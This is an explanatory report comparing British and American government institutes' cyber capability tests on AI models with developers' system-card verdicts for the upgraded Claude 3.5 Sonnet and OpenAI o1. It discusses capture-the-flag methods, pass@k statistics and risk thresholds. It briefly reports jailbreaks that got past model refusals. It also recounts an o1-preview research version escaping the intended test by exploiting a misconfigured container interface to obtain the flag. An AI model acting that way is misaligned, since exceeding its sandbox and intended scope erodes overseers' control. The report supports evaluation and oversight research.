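# Government institute cyber tests compared with developers' own verdicts on the same AI models

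## What the institutes measure and what the developers decide

Before releasing a new AI model, the companies that build the most capable systems test how much it could help someone attack computer networks. Two government institutes, one British and one American, run their own tests on many of the same models. The company publishes its results and conclusion in a system card, a document released with the model. The institutes publish their results separately, and not always. The two sets of findings can sometimes be compared directly, but the comparison often takes care, because an institute reports how many tasks a model solved, while a company reports whether the model is dangerous enough to need extra protection, and there is no fixed rule for getting from a score to a verdict.

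### The two institutes

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023, at the time of its AI summit at Bletchley Park, from a taskforce it had started earlier that year. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work to security and crime risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Its remit still includes cyber testing but no longer covers bias or freedom of speech.

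The US Department of Commerce announced its own AI Safety Institute (US AISI) in the same month of 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI kept the voluntary testing of American models for national-security risks, including cyber risks, and also became responsible for assessing foreign systems, which is why it tested Chinese models.

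Neither US AISI nor UK AISI started out with legal power to hold back a release. They see unreleased models because developers have agreed to give them access. In late 2024 they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and they described their procedure step by step in the technical report on the Sonnet model.

### How a cyber test works

Most of the cyber tests in that report are capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), a format from hacking competitions. The tester builds a deliberately vulnerable system and hides a "flag" in it, usually a random string. To reach the flag, a model has to take some of the steps an attacker would, such as finding the weakness, writing code that exploits it, and perhaps using what it finds on one machine to get into another. In one UK AISI task, the model must exploit an unsecured terminal, take login credentials from it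 and use them against a target machine.

A language model by itself only produces text, so the testers put it inside a scaffold, software that lets it use tools and act in steps. The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing the task, a list of the tools and a record of the steps so far. The model writes some reasoning, then proposes an action. The scaffold turns that action into a command, runs it in a sealed-off virtual environment, adds the result to the record and sends the next prompt. In the 2024 tests, the tools included a command line, a Python interpreter, a file editor and Ghidra, a program for reverse-engineering compiled software. The environment was Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security tools installed.

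The loop runs until the model submits the flag or uses up its budget. US AISI allowed 100 messages per attempt, with one tool call in each, and cut off any shell command after 180 seconds. Testers can also set the budget in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. US AISI found that halving the allowance to 50 messages would have lowered the upgraded Sonnet's score by less than 1%, while a limit of 15 would have significantly lowered the score of every model in the test. A model that can keep making progress for much longer would presumably benefit more from extra messages, so a budget that is ample for one generation may be too small for the next.

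CTF scoring automatically checks whether the model's answer matches the flag. UK AISI also manually accepted some answers that contained the right flag in the wrong format, because the prompt was ambiguous. Automatic scoring makes results easy to produce and hard to dispute, but it doesn't capture partial progress. A model that completes most of an attack and fails at the last step scores zero, the same as a model that never got started. UK AISI therefore repeated a few failed tasks with a human operator, who gave the model hints or edited its steps, to find out how much help it needed.

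The choice of tasks also matters. US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 CTF tasks from four professional-level competitions. Each task lists the time the first human team took to solve it, which ranges from 2 minutes to 1,494 minutes (about 25 hours). UK AISI used 15 public competition tasks and 32 private ones written by its own and outside experts. Public tasks allow comparison with human results, but the solutions may be in a model's training data. Private tasks reduce that risk, but outsiders cannot rerun them to check the score.

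Results also depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, scaffolds and budget. The institutes first ran their tests on a separate development set, read the results, and fixed prompts and environments before running the full set. UK AISI still found faults afterwards, including a Python tool that timed out, and performance rose when it fixed them. It also tried only one agent design. Both institutes had limited time with the models and spent far less per task than a human expert would have cost. They warned that the results might understate the models' abilities.

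A success proves that the model can do the task, but a model that fails might still succeed with a different scaffold, a larger budget or more tries. CTF scores are therefore closer to a lower bound on a model's ability than to an upper bound. They also cover short, self-contained problems. UK AISI's later tests add cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to chain many attack steps together.

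### Reading a pass@k score

Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts, so the score depends on the number of attempts allowed. If a model has probability p of solving a task in a single attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With ten attempts, a 1% chance per attempt becomes nearly 10%, a 10% chance becomes about 65%, and a 50% chance becomes 99.9%.

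The institutes count this way because in many tasks a user can easily check whether an attempt has worked and, if not, try again. This reasoning fits someone looking for a flaw in a copy of a program on their own computer. It fits less well where a failed attempt would set off an alarm, and there the single-attempt rate, pass@1, is probably the better guide.

An average pass@1 can't be converted into a pass@10 with the formula 1 − (1 − p)^10, though it is easy to make this mistake when a system card gives one figure and an institute gives the other. A model with an average pass@1 of 25% on 40 tasks will have a pass@10 of about 94% if it has a 25% chance on every task, but only 25% if it always solves ten of the tasks and never solves the other thirty. Real results can lie anywhere between these extremes. On Cybench in 2024, the models were much closer to the second, with a handful of tasks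 they solved nearly every time and a majority they never solved.

Small task sets also produce wide margins of error. The institutes calculated the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of scores across tasks by the square root of the number of tasks. For a pass@10 near 30% on 40 tasks, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, and a single task is worth 2.5 points. A gap of a few points between two testers or two models is therefore not evidence of a real difference.

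### UK AISI's capability scale

A percentage is hard to interpret without some idea of how difficult the tasks were. UK AISI rated its tasks by the skill level a person would need to solve them.

| Level | Name | Skill it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No skills | No cybersecurity skills in the area |
| 1 | Technical non-expert | Little or no knowledge of cybersecurity but some technical expertise, as a software engineer might have |
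| 2 | Cybersecurity apprentice | 1 to 3 years of professional experience |
| 3 | Cybersecurity practitioner | 3 to 10 years of professional experience |
| 4 | Cybersecurity expert | A veteran with deep knowledge of several areas |
| 5 | Moderately resourced nation state | The skills of a state with moderate resources |
| 6 | Well-resourced nation state | The skills of a state with ample resources |

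The people who wrote or adapted a task proposed its rating, and a cybersecurity researcher at the institute then adjusted the ratings to make them consistent. They rated each task separately in up to nine areas, such as finding vulnerabilities, exploiting them and operating across networks, so one task can have several levels. Breaking out of a "chroot jail", a restricted part of a file system, is rated apprentice level for exploitation and non-expert level for network operations.

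The scale grades puzzles, so solving apprentice-level tasks does not show that a model is as good as an apprentice. UK AISI itself warned that the tasks may not reflect the real work of the people it named the levels after. In 2024 most of the tasks were at levels 1 and 2, with a few at levels 3 and 4 and none above. UK AISI could therefore learn little from that test about expert-level ability, and nothing about the abilities of states.

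### System cards and OpenAI's thresholds

Developers use many of the same methods and some of the same public tasks as the institutes, but they use them to reach a decision, which they publish in a system card. Older cards are often called model cards, and their scope has grown considerably. In its card for o1, OpenAI (2024) covered its own safety tests, outside testers' attempts to make the model misbehave, and its assessment of severe risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview runs to more than 240 pages and covers the model's training, the release decision, weapons risks, cyber, the model's own conduct and its general abilities. Cards can also change after publication. OpenAI (2026) made dated additions to the card for GPT-6 Astra several weeks after that model came out. Cards do not always include the institutes' findings. OpenAI mentioned in the o1 card that both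 institutes had tested a version of the model, but it did not include their results.

The relevant part of a card is the developer's verdict on whether the model crosses a cyber risk threshold or needs extra protection. A threshold is a level of capability at which the developer's policy calls for stronger measures. OpenAI keeps its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, which it first issued in a "Beta" version in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023).

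Under that version, which still applied to o1, OpenAI rated a model low, medium, high or critical in each of several risk areas, including cybersecurity. The release rule used the rating after mitigations, which are safeguards such as refusals, filters and limits on access. OpenAI could deploy a model rated low or medium. It could continue developing a model rated high but not deploy it, and could do neither with a model rated critical.

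In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the levels to two, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines both for cyber. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. A model is Critical if, with tools and without human intervention, it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker) of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets given only a general goal.

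The consequences of a rating changed along with the definitions. OpenAI may release a High model once it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. It must also meet a High standard of security, and it needs protections against the model's own misbehavior before large-scale internal use. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI is to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. A "high" rating in a 2024 card described the risk left after safeguards and blocked release, while "High" in cards since 2025 describes what the model can do and sets the conditions for release.

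OpenAI ties these definitions to "severe harm", which its framework defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model could therefore be of real use to ordinary criminals and still fall short of High. The definitions also contain no scores, so nobody can look up what pass@10 on which tasks amounts to removing a bottleneck, or whether a simulated network without active defenders is "reasonably hardened". OpenAI decides that for each model. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

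On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating, the upper threshold, for Astra, a model then in development. It also said that it had rated earlier models up to GPT-5.6 Sol as High. On 18 August it said that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach Critical, under stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

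### Anthropic's policy and the missing cyber threshold

Anthropic's counterpart, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), took effect on 15 October of that year. It sets formal capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for the automation of AI research, but not for cyber. When a model reaches one of these thresholds, Anthropic has to move from its baseline protections, which it calls ASL-2, to a stricter set.

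Cyber was the only entry in a separate list of capabilities that Anthropic thought needed significant investigation and might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic described "Cyber Operations" as the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks, for example by discovering new chains of zero-day exploits, developing complex malware or running extensive network intrusions that are hard to detect. It promised to consult experts, test models before or after release, consider giving some users more access than others, and document notable results. It set no threshold and required no particular safeguards, saying that the right level was not yet clear and that the defensive uses of the same abilities might make stricter protections unnecessary.

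The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that month, therefore had no formal cyber threshold to cross. Anthropic revised the policy twice in 2025 without adding one. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and has four thresholds: known types of chemical and biological weapons, new types of such weapons, sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes positions, and automated research in key fields. None covers cyber, and the 2024 entry on cyber operations is gone. Version 3.4 of July 2026, the fourth revision since, keeps thresholds in the same four areas.

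Anthropic still reaches conclusions about cyber. It restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, largely because of the model's cyber abilities. But it reported the cyber tests in a separate chapter, outside the evaluations under the policy, and added in a footnote that the decision to restrict access did not stem from the policy's requirements. For a Claude model, then, the verdict on cyber is a decision about protection and access that isn't based on a written threshold. Anthropic can therefore act before a model reaches a predefined level, but outsiders have less to check its decision against.

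### Comparing a measurement with a verdict

The institutes are careful not to issue verdicts. In the 2024 report, US AISI and UK AISI said that nobody should take their results as indicating whether a system is "safe or appropriate for release". They called their findings preliminary and partial, and said that judging the size and likelihood of a risk requires many facts they had not examined. Those facts likely include how many attackers would use the model, how well its safeguards hold and how quickly defenders could respond.

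Developers judge their models against thresholds they wrote themselves and can rewrite. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is an employee, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. That version also introduced regular Risk Reports, which make the reasoning more visible, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

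An institute therefore cannot strictly contradict a developer's verdict, because it never says whether a model is above or below the developer's threshold. We can still ask narrower questions, the simplest being whether the two sides' measurements agree. They can be compared only if both sides measured roughly the same thing: the same or very similar tasks, with a similar budget, the same k, and the same checkpoint (saved version of the model). The measurements agree if the scores lie within each other's margins of error and conflict if they lie further apart. When they conflict, the first possible cause to check is elicitation.

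A separate question is whether the verdict fits the institute's evidence. This involves comparing the abilities the institute observed with those described in the developer's threshold, taken as written. For example, if OpenAI places a model below High, the verdict fits if the institute has seen the model solve beginners' puzzles and fail at most others, but not if it has seen the model carry out a complete attack on a well-defended network. Because failures are weaker evidence than successes, an institute's results can count heavily against a verdict of "below the threshold" but can only moderately support one. Where there is no threshold, as with Anthropic, the question is whether the company's protections suit the abilities the institute found. A verdict can fail to fit even when the measurements agree, for instance if both sides see the same strong results and the developer reads its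 own threshold too generously.

Sometimes an institute's tests cannot be compared with the developer's verdict. The institute may have published nothing about the model, or may have tested abilities that the developer's verdict does not depend on. It may have tested an early checkpoint that differed in important ways from the released model. The developer may also have published a conclusion without the results behind it. Missing information shows neither agreement nor disagreement, so the lack of an institute's objection to a system card does not confirm the developer's verdict.

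## The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024

The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, was the first model that the American and British institutes tested together. The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the release, according to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a summary published with the full technical report on 19 November.

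Publishing results in this much detail was unusual. UK AISI had also tested the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, but Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* mentions that test without giving any results. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reported that UK AISI often keeps its findings private and cites security and intellectual property as its reasons.

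Both institutes ran the same tasks on older models for comparison. UK AISI used the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, and US AISI added OpenAI's o1-preview. Both institutes had tuned their agents mainly for the two Sonnet models, so the OpenAI models may have done worse than they could have. The comparison between the two Sonnets is therefore the fairest, and it best shows what the upgrade changed.

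### UK AISI's 47 tasks

The 15 public tasks in UK AISI's suite came from CSAW, a hacking competition that a lab at New York University runs. UK AISI deliberately kept the prompts short, typically giving the model the address where the flag was hidden and asking it to find the flag. Where the competition's instructions to human contestants were more detailed, UK AISI shortened them to match.

US AISI and UK AISI reported these pass@10 scores:

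| Difficulty | Tasks | Upgraded Sonnet | June Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | 29 | 90% | 82% | 52% |
| Cybersecurity apprentice | 14 | 36% | 29% | 0% |
| Practitioner or above | 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(The three groups add up to 46 tasks, and the institutes do not explain where the remaining one belongs.)

The percentages make the upgrade look larger than it was. At the apprentice level, 36% is five of the 14 tasks and 29% is four, and the standard error on five out of 14 is about 13 percentage points. At the non-expert level, the gap is about two tasks, with standard errors of 6 or 7 points. Chance is unlikely to explain why GPT-4o scored so far below both Sonnets, although the tuning may account for part of the gap.

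The upgraded model solved four tasks that both the June version and GPT-4o failed: "my first pwnie", "XXS Attack", "Password Timing Attack" and "SQL Injection 3". Only the last needed apprentice-level skill in finding vulnerabilities. The net gain over the June version was only about three tasks, so the older model probably solved at least one that the newer one missed.

UK AISI also broke the results down by skill. The clearest gain was in exploiting vulnerabilities at the non-expert level, where the upgraded model solved 82% of 17 tasks and the June version solved 59%. In finding vulnerabilities, the two were about equal on non-expert tasks, and the upgraded model led by 36% to 22% on apprentice tasks, a difference UK AISI put within the margin of error. In network operations, the upgraded model solved 72% of 18 non-expert tasks and the June version solved 61%, also within the margin of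 error. The upgraded model failed all four harder network operations tasks.

Planning and carrying out a longer attack is probably the skill that matters most for real harm, but UK AISI had not designed the automated tests to cover this area thoroughly and said it could not draw strong conclusions from them. The upgraded model solved 69% of the non-expert tasks rated for attack planning and 75% of those rated for execution. It failed all eight tasks that needed apprentice-level skill or more.

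UK AISI also compared the public and private tasks and found slightly lower scores on the private ones, as one would expect if some public solutions had leaked into the training data. But the two sets also differed in difficulty and subject, and the people who rated the tasks knew which ones were public. UK AISI concluded that leaked solutions did not explain the overall results.

### Giving the model human help

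UK AISI used two methods to give the model human help on three tasks it had failed by itself. In "hinting", the tester put part of the solution into the prompt, such as a detailed description of the vulnerability, to see whether the model could exploit a flaw it had not found itself. In "trajectory intervention", the tester watched the model work and could approve, edit or regenerate each step, or give advice when the model got stuck.

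The hardest of the three tasks was "My Place", which UK AISI rated between practitioner and expert level. The model had to exploit three vulnerabilities to gain administrator rights. It consistently found two of them. The third, a cryptographic flaw, was the core of the task, and the model showed no sign of being able to exploit it, even with extra hints.

"Cookie Injection" was an apprentice-level task from the public set. To solve it, the model had to obtain an administrator's login by tampering with a cookie, a small piece of data that websites use to recognize visitors, and then change the site. The model sometimes suggested the right vulnerability but found no workable way to exploit it. It still failed to write a working exploit after the tester gave it the correct strategy and a skeleton of the code.

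In "DNS Cache Poisoning", a private apprentice-level task, the model had to corrupt a stored table of internet addresses to send victims to a machine the attacker chose. It failed all ten automated attempts. With an operator's help, it then found every device on the network and, once it understood the task, made a correct plan but could not carry it out.

On all three tasks, the model could do part of the analysis but could not turn it into a working attack. This is better evidence of a real limit than the automated scores alone, because the hints and skeleton code should have fixed at least one of the failures if the main problem had been a poor scaffold or a vague prompt. However, the sample is very small, and a more skilled operator or more time might have produced a different result.

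The probing also revealed some useful ability that the scores don't reflect. A model that finds two of the three flaws in an expert-level target could save time for an attacker who knows how to write exploits, though neither institute measured how much.

### Cybench

US AISI moved the 40 Cybench tasks to Inspect, a framework for running AI tests, and fixed bugs in some of them, so its scores are not strictly comparable with those of testers who used the original version. Each model attempted every task ten times, for a total of 400 attempts per model.

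| Model | Tasks solved at least once | Pass@10 | Pass@1 (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Sonnet | 13 of 40 | 32.5% | 26.5% ± 6.6 |
| June Sonnet | 14 of 40 | 35% | 25.3% ± 6.4 |
| o1-preview | 14 of 40 | 35% | 25.8% ± 6.5 |
| GPT-4o | 12 of 40 | 30% | 19.0% ± 5.4 |

US AISI and UK AISI report in their summary that the upgraded model solved 32.5% of the tasks and the best comparison model, o1-preview, solved 35%, a difference of one task. The per-task results in their technical report imply that o1-preview solved the same 13 tasks as the upgraded Sonnet, plus one that took the first human team nine minutes. o1-preview solved that extra task in only one of its ten attempts, so the two models would have tied if that attempt had failed.

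The gap is also well inside the standard error of about 7 points. That error mostly reflects which tasks are in the set, and since both models faced the same tasks, comparing them task by task is fairer. The standard error of the difference then falls to about 2.5 points, as large as the difference itself. At pass@1, the order reverses and the upgraded Sonnet is slightly ahead. US AISI said that the differences between the upgraded Sonnet and the best comparison models were smaller than the measurement error.

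The June version also solved 14 tasks, so US AISI found no measurable improvement from the upgrade at all.

Which tasks the model solved is more informative than the ranking. The upgraded Sonnet solved ten of the 12 tasks that had taken the first human team 20 minutes or less, most of them in every attempt. It solved only three of the other 28. The hardest of these had taken the first team 75 minutes, and the model managed it in two attempts out of ten. None of the four models solved any of the 16 tasks that had taken humans longer than that. The human times are a rough guide, since team sizes varied and one of the four competitions counted only its top eight teams, but the drop is steep enough to survive that. (By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was solving every Cybench task Anthropic gave it, so the benchmark no longer separates the best models.)

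### What the tests left out

Besides the short access, single agent design and shortage of hard tasks, the institutes noted that they had tested a pre-release version, which may have differed from the final one. They planned more testing after the release. In December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) used the upgraded Sonnet again as a comparison model when they tested OpenAI's o1.

The gaps in subject matter are more serious. UK AISI left three of its nine skill areas untested: social engineering (tricking people into giving access), writing malicious code, and knowledge of critical national infrastructure. US AISI listed several more skills to test in future work, such as finding flaws in large, realistic codebases, gathering public information about a target, and moving through a company network without setting off its defenses.

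A model that fails apprentice-level puzzles would probably also fail to move undetected through a defended network, which requires the kind of long, reliable execution at which the upgraded Sonnet was weakest. Failing the puzzles is weaker evidence about social engineering, because writing a convincing message to an employee is a language task, and a model can be good at it without being able to exploit anything. The same may be true of some malicious code, since adapting existing malware needn't involve finding a new flaw. UK AISI suggested studying these areas by measuring how much a model helps real people, or by having experts probe it, because automated puzzles are poorly suited to them.

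### Anthropic's conclusion

Anthropic also tested the model with CTFs, covering binary exploitation, reverse engineering, cryptography, and web and network security. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, which accompanied the October release, reports the results in one sentence: the model "improved in solving certain types of capture-the-flag challenges." Anthropic did not say which types the model improved on, how many tasks it used, how many attempts it allowed or what the scores were.

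Anthropic concluded that the model did not show capabilities requiring ASL-3 safeguards in any domain. ASL-3, the next tier above the ASL-2 baseline, would have required defenses that withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and security strong enough to keep criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). In its release announcement, Anthropic said that the ASL-2 standard "remains appropriate".

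Anthropic explained its reasoning in more detail for one new feature, the model's ability to operate a computer by reading the screen and moving the mouse. It thought this was unlikely to add much to what existing tools could do. It accepted that the feature might help novices run attack scripts, but argued that people who needed that kind of help would probably lack the knowledge to pose an extreme threat. Anthropic cited no experiment for this claim about attackers. The institutes' cyber agents worked through a command line and other text tools, so their results cannot confirm or refute the claim.

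The addendum mentions the two institutes' joint test but reports none of its results, although Anthropic had received them before the release. It also does not say whether the findings affected the verdict. The results did not become public until 19 November.

### Whether the two sides agree

Anthropic's findings and those of the two institutes appear to be consistent. Anthropic reported an improvement on some kinds of CTF, and UK AISI found its clearest improvement in exploitation at the non-expert level. US AISI found no measurable gain on Cybench, but a small improvement could easily go undetected there because most of the 40 tasks are far too hard for the model and many of the rest are too easy.

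The institutes' results also fit Anthropic's verdict. The model solved about a third of apprentice-level puzzles and couldn't finish an exploit even after a tester gave it the strategy, so it was far from able to automate a sophisticated attack. Nothing in the November report suggests that Anthropic should have applied stricter protections because of the model's cyber abilities.

The agreement means little because Anthropic gave no scores that the institutes' figures could contradict. The addendum's phrase "certain types" of challenge could describe a gain of one task or of twenty. Anthropic could have used the same sentence even if UK AISI had found a 60% success rate at the apprentice level.

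The verdict itself was nearly as hard to contradict. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyber, so "did not require ASL-3 safeguards" had no fixed meaning in that domain. Only an extreme result, such as the model carrying out an expert-level attack by itself, would have clearly conflicted with it. Because there was no threshold to check, the agreement between the test results and the verdict rules out only a gross error by Anthropic.

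Anthropic may have had an informal cyber threshold for the October model. When it tested the June version, it set numerical "thresholds of concern" for each domain, including cyber, according to its addendum for that model. If a model exceeded one, a council of company officials and outside experts would decide whether it needed more tests or stronger protection. Anthropic said the June version stayed below the thresholds but never published their values. It did not mention the thresholds in October, so outsiders cannot tell whether it used them again.

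The October verdict also came from less than the policy's full procedure. The policy begins with a preliminary check of whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one comprehensively assessed. One trigger is a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. Another is six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic said that the upgraded Sonnet had not triggered the full protocol and that it had tested the model anyway. This testing was more than the policy required, but Anthropic did not have to make the detailed case required in a comprehensive assessment.

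The institutes also tested the model's safeguards. US AISI took harmful requests from a public collection, including some for help with cybercrime, and tried four jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Without a jailbreak, 98% of the answers got the lowest score for helpfulness. With any of the four, at least half scored 4 or 5 out of 5, as judged by an automated grader that US AISI and UK AISI had checked against 50 answers scored by staff. UK AISI also found that users could routinely get around the safeguards it tested. So anyone willing to look up a jailbreak could probably have used much of whatever cyber ability the model had. Anthropic's verdict was reasonable because the model could do little, so it depended on the capability tests being right.

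Those tests could give Anthropic's decision only limited support. UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME that the science of evaluations was not strong enough to "confidently rule out all risks". The November report was therefore not a government endorsement of the decision.

A direct comparison of scores became possible only in 2025, when Anthropic included figures for the October model as a baseline in the system card for the next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In Anthropic's tests, the October model had solved 14 of 34 Cybench tasks (41%) at least once, compared with 13 of 40 (32.5%) in US AISI's. Anthropic had left out six of the 40 tasks. If the model had failed all six, it would have scored 35% on the full set, one task more than US AISI found. The two results are close, although the setups were not identical.

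Anthropic's private tasks gave similar results. The October model solved 11 of 23 easy tasks, which Anthropic expected to take a person less than three hours, and two of 13 medium ones, expected to take three to five. These figures make it more likely that Anthropic had seen the same modest abilities in October as the institutes had, but they don't supply the missing threshold. In the same card, Anthropic said that Cybench was not "load-bearing" for its view of the danger, and that it was still uncertain whether the help a model could give unsophisticated attackers would be a catastrophic risk at all.

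## OpenAI o1, December 2024

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024 as the successor to o1-preview, which had come out in September. It had trained both models to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. This time OpenAI and the institutes all published cyber scores, and both sides had also tested o1-preview, which serves as a shared baseline. OpenAI found that o1 did about as well as o1-preview or worse on hacking tasks, while US AISI found that it did better.

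The institutes shared their initial findings with OpenAI before the release, but the company left their tests out of its system card, and the results became public only on 18 December.

### OpenAI's scores and the Low rating

OpenAI tested o1 on more than a hundred capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges from high-school, collegiate and professional competitions. For the collegiate and professional sets, an in-house expert kept only tasks that needed "non-trivial exploitation", meaning a solver had to chain at least two steps and could not just copy a textbook example. OpenAI did not apply this rule to the high-school set and did not use that set in its risk evaluations. The model worked in Kali Linux, with up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt and 12 attempts per task.

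At pass@12, o1 solved 46% of the high-school tasks, 13% of the collegiate ones and 13% of the professional ones, while o1-preview solved 50%, 25% and 16%. OpenAI described o1's performance as comparable to or worse than o1-preview's, and said the gap was largely because o1-preview followed instructions better. It said o1 often began with a sensible strategy and could correct its own code, but sometimes carried out good ideas badly or stuck with an approach that wasn't working.

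OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group rated o1 Low for cyber, the same as o1-preview. Its stated reason was that o1 "does not sufficiently advance real-world vulnerability exploitation capabilities" to indicate medium risk.

The scores for o1-preview are a warning about how much weight this test can bear. OpenAI had already published scores for that model in September, in OpenAI's *o1 system card*, and it published scores for a newer model, o3-mini, the following January in OpenAI's *o3 mini system card*. All of these are pass@12 scores on the same three kinds of task:

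| Model tested | Card | High school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, near-final version | September 2024 | 26.7% | 0% | 2.5% |
| o1-preview, final version | September 2024 | 43.0% | 0% | 7.3% |
| o1-preview | December 2024 | 50% | 25% | 16% |
| o1, near-final version | December 2024 | 46% | 13% | 13% |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 61% | 21% | 21% |

Between September and December, o1-preview's collegiate score rose from zero to 25% and its professional score more than doubled. OpenAI said its results differed "slightly" from the earlier ones because of an updated evaluation method, but did not explain what it had changed. At every level, the change in o1-preview's score is larger than the gap between o1-preview and o1.

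OpenAI also gave no margins of error and did not say how many tasks each level contained, so outsiders cannot check whether the gap could be due to chance. The collegiate set, where the gap is widest, is much smaller than the professional set, according to OpenAI's September card. If it had 24 tasks, for example, scores of 25% and 13% would mean six tasks solved and three tasks solved.

Solving a task also doesn't always require the skill its designers meant to test. In September, OpenAI reported that most of the solutions o1-preview and o1-mini found were shortcuts the competition organizers had not foreseen. In one attempt, the target failed to start because of a bug in the test setup. A research version of o1-preview scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface for the test's virtual containers, and used it to start a new copy of the target with a command that printed the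 flag. OpenAI considered the behavior benign and saw nothing like it when testing o1. The episode arguably resembles a real intrusion more than the intended puzzle did, but either would count as one solved task.

### US AISI's Cybench results

US AISI ran Cybench with the same tasks and limits as in its test of the upgraded Sonnet. US AISI and UK AISI reported these results:

| Model | Tasks solved at least once | Pass@10 (± standard error) | Pass@1 (± standard error) |
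|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 18 of 40 | 45.0% ± 8.0 | 34.5% ± 7.1 |
| Upgraded Sonnet | 14 of 40 | 35.0% ± 7.6 | 29.8% ± 6.9 |
| o1-preview | 14 of 40 | 35.0% ± 7.6 | 25.8% ± 6.5 |
| June Sonnet | 13 of 40 | 32.5% ± 7.6 | 26.2% ± 6.5 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 40 | 27.5% ± 7.1 | 21.0% ± 5.8 |

o1 solved every task that any of the other models solved, and three that none of them did. All three were cryptography challenges: "noisy-crc", "Permuted" and "Partial Tenacity", which had taken the first human team 36, 42 and 65 minutes. o1 solved them in one, ten and three of its ten attempts.

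o1 did not solve harder tasks than the earlier models had, at least as measured by human solving time. It solved all 12 tasks that had taken the first human team 20 minutes or less, and six of the 12 that had taken between 29 and 75 minutes. It solved none of the 16 that had taken longer than 75 minutes, and neither did any other model. So o1 filled gaps below a ceiling that already existed.

Longer attempts helped o1 more than they helped the other models. US AISI found that o1 was no faster than the most efficient of them on tasks that needed few messages, but it kept solving tasks after the others had leveled off.

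Experts from US AISI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) also read transcripts of the models' attempts. They judged how difficult and realistic the tasks were, and what each model's strengths and weaknesses might mean for real attacks. Their conclusions could have helped connect puzzle scores to real-world risk, but the institutes did not publish them with the scores.

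### How much a lead of four tasks shows

o1's lead of 10 percentage points over o1-preview is small relative to US AISI's error bars. If the two scores came from independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be √(8.0² + 7.6²), or about 11 points.

The samples are not independent, though, because both models attempted the same 40 tasks. As with the two Sonnets, a paired, task-by-task comparison is fairer. o1 solved four tasks that o1-preview did not: the three cryptography tasks and one that another model also solved. On each of the other 36 tasks, either both models succeeded at least once or neither did.

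If the two models were equally good, each task on which they differed would be as likely to favor one as the other, and the chance that all four would favor o1 would be (1/2)^4, or 6.25%. The usual two-sided sign test doubles this to 12.5%, because it also counts the equally notable result of all four favoring o1-preview. That is above the common 5% threshold, so o1's lead could be due to chance.

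However, a two-sided sign test cannot reach the 5% significance level with only four differing tasks. It needs at least six, with the same model ahead on all of them, which gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)^6, or about 3%. Here o1 was ahead on all four, the most one-sided result possible, so the test cannot confirm that o1 is better, but it gives no reason to think the models are equal either.

The sign test is safer to rely on here than a calculation based on the standard error, which makes the lead look stronger. The paired standard error of the difference is about 4.8 points, so the 10-point lead is 2.1 standard errors, just past the conventional cutoff for statistical significance. That cutoff assumes that the average difference roughly follows a bell curve, which is a poor assumption when 36 of the 40 differences are zero. The sign test doesn't need this assumption.

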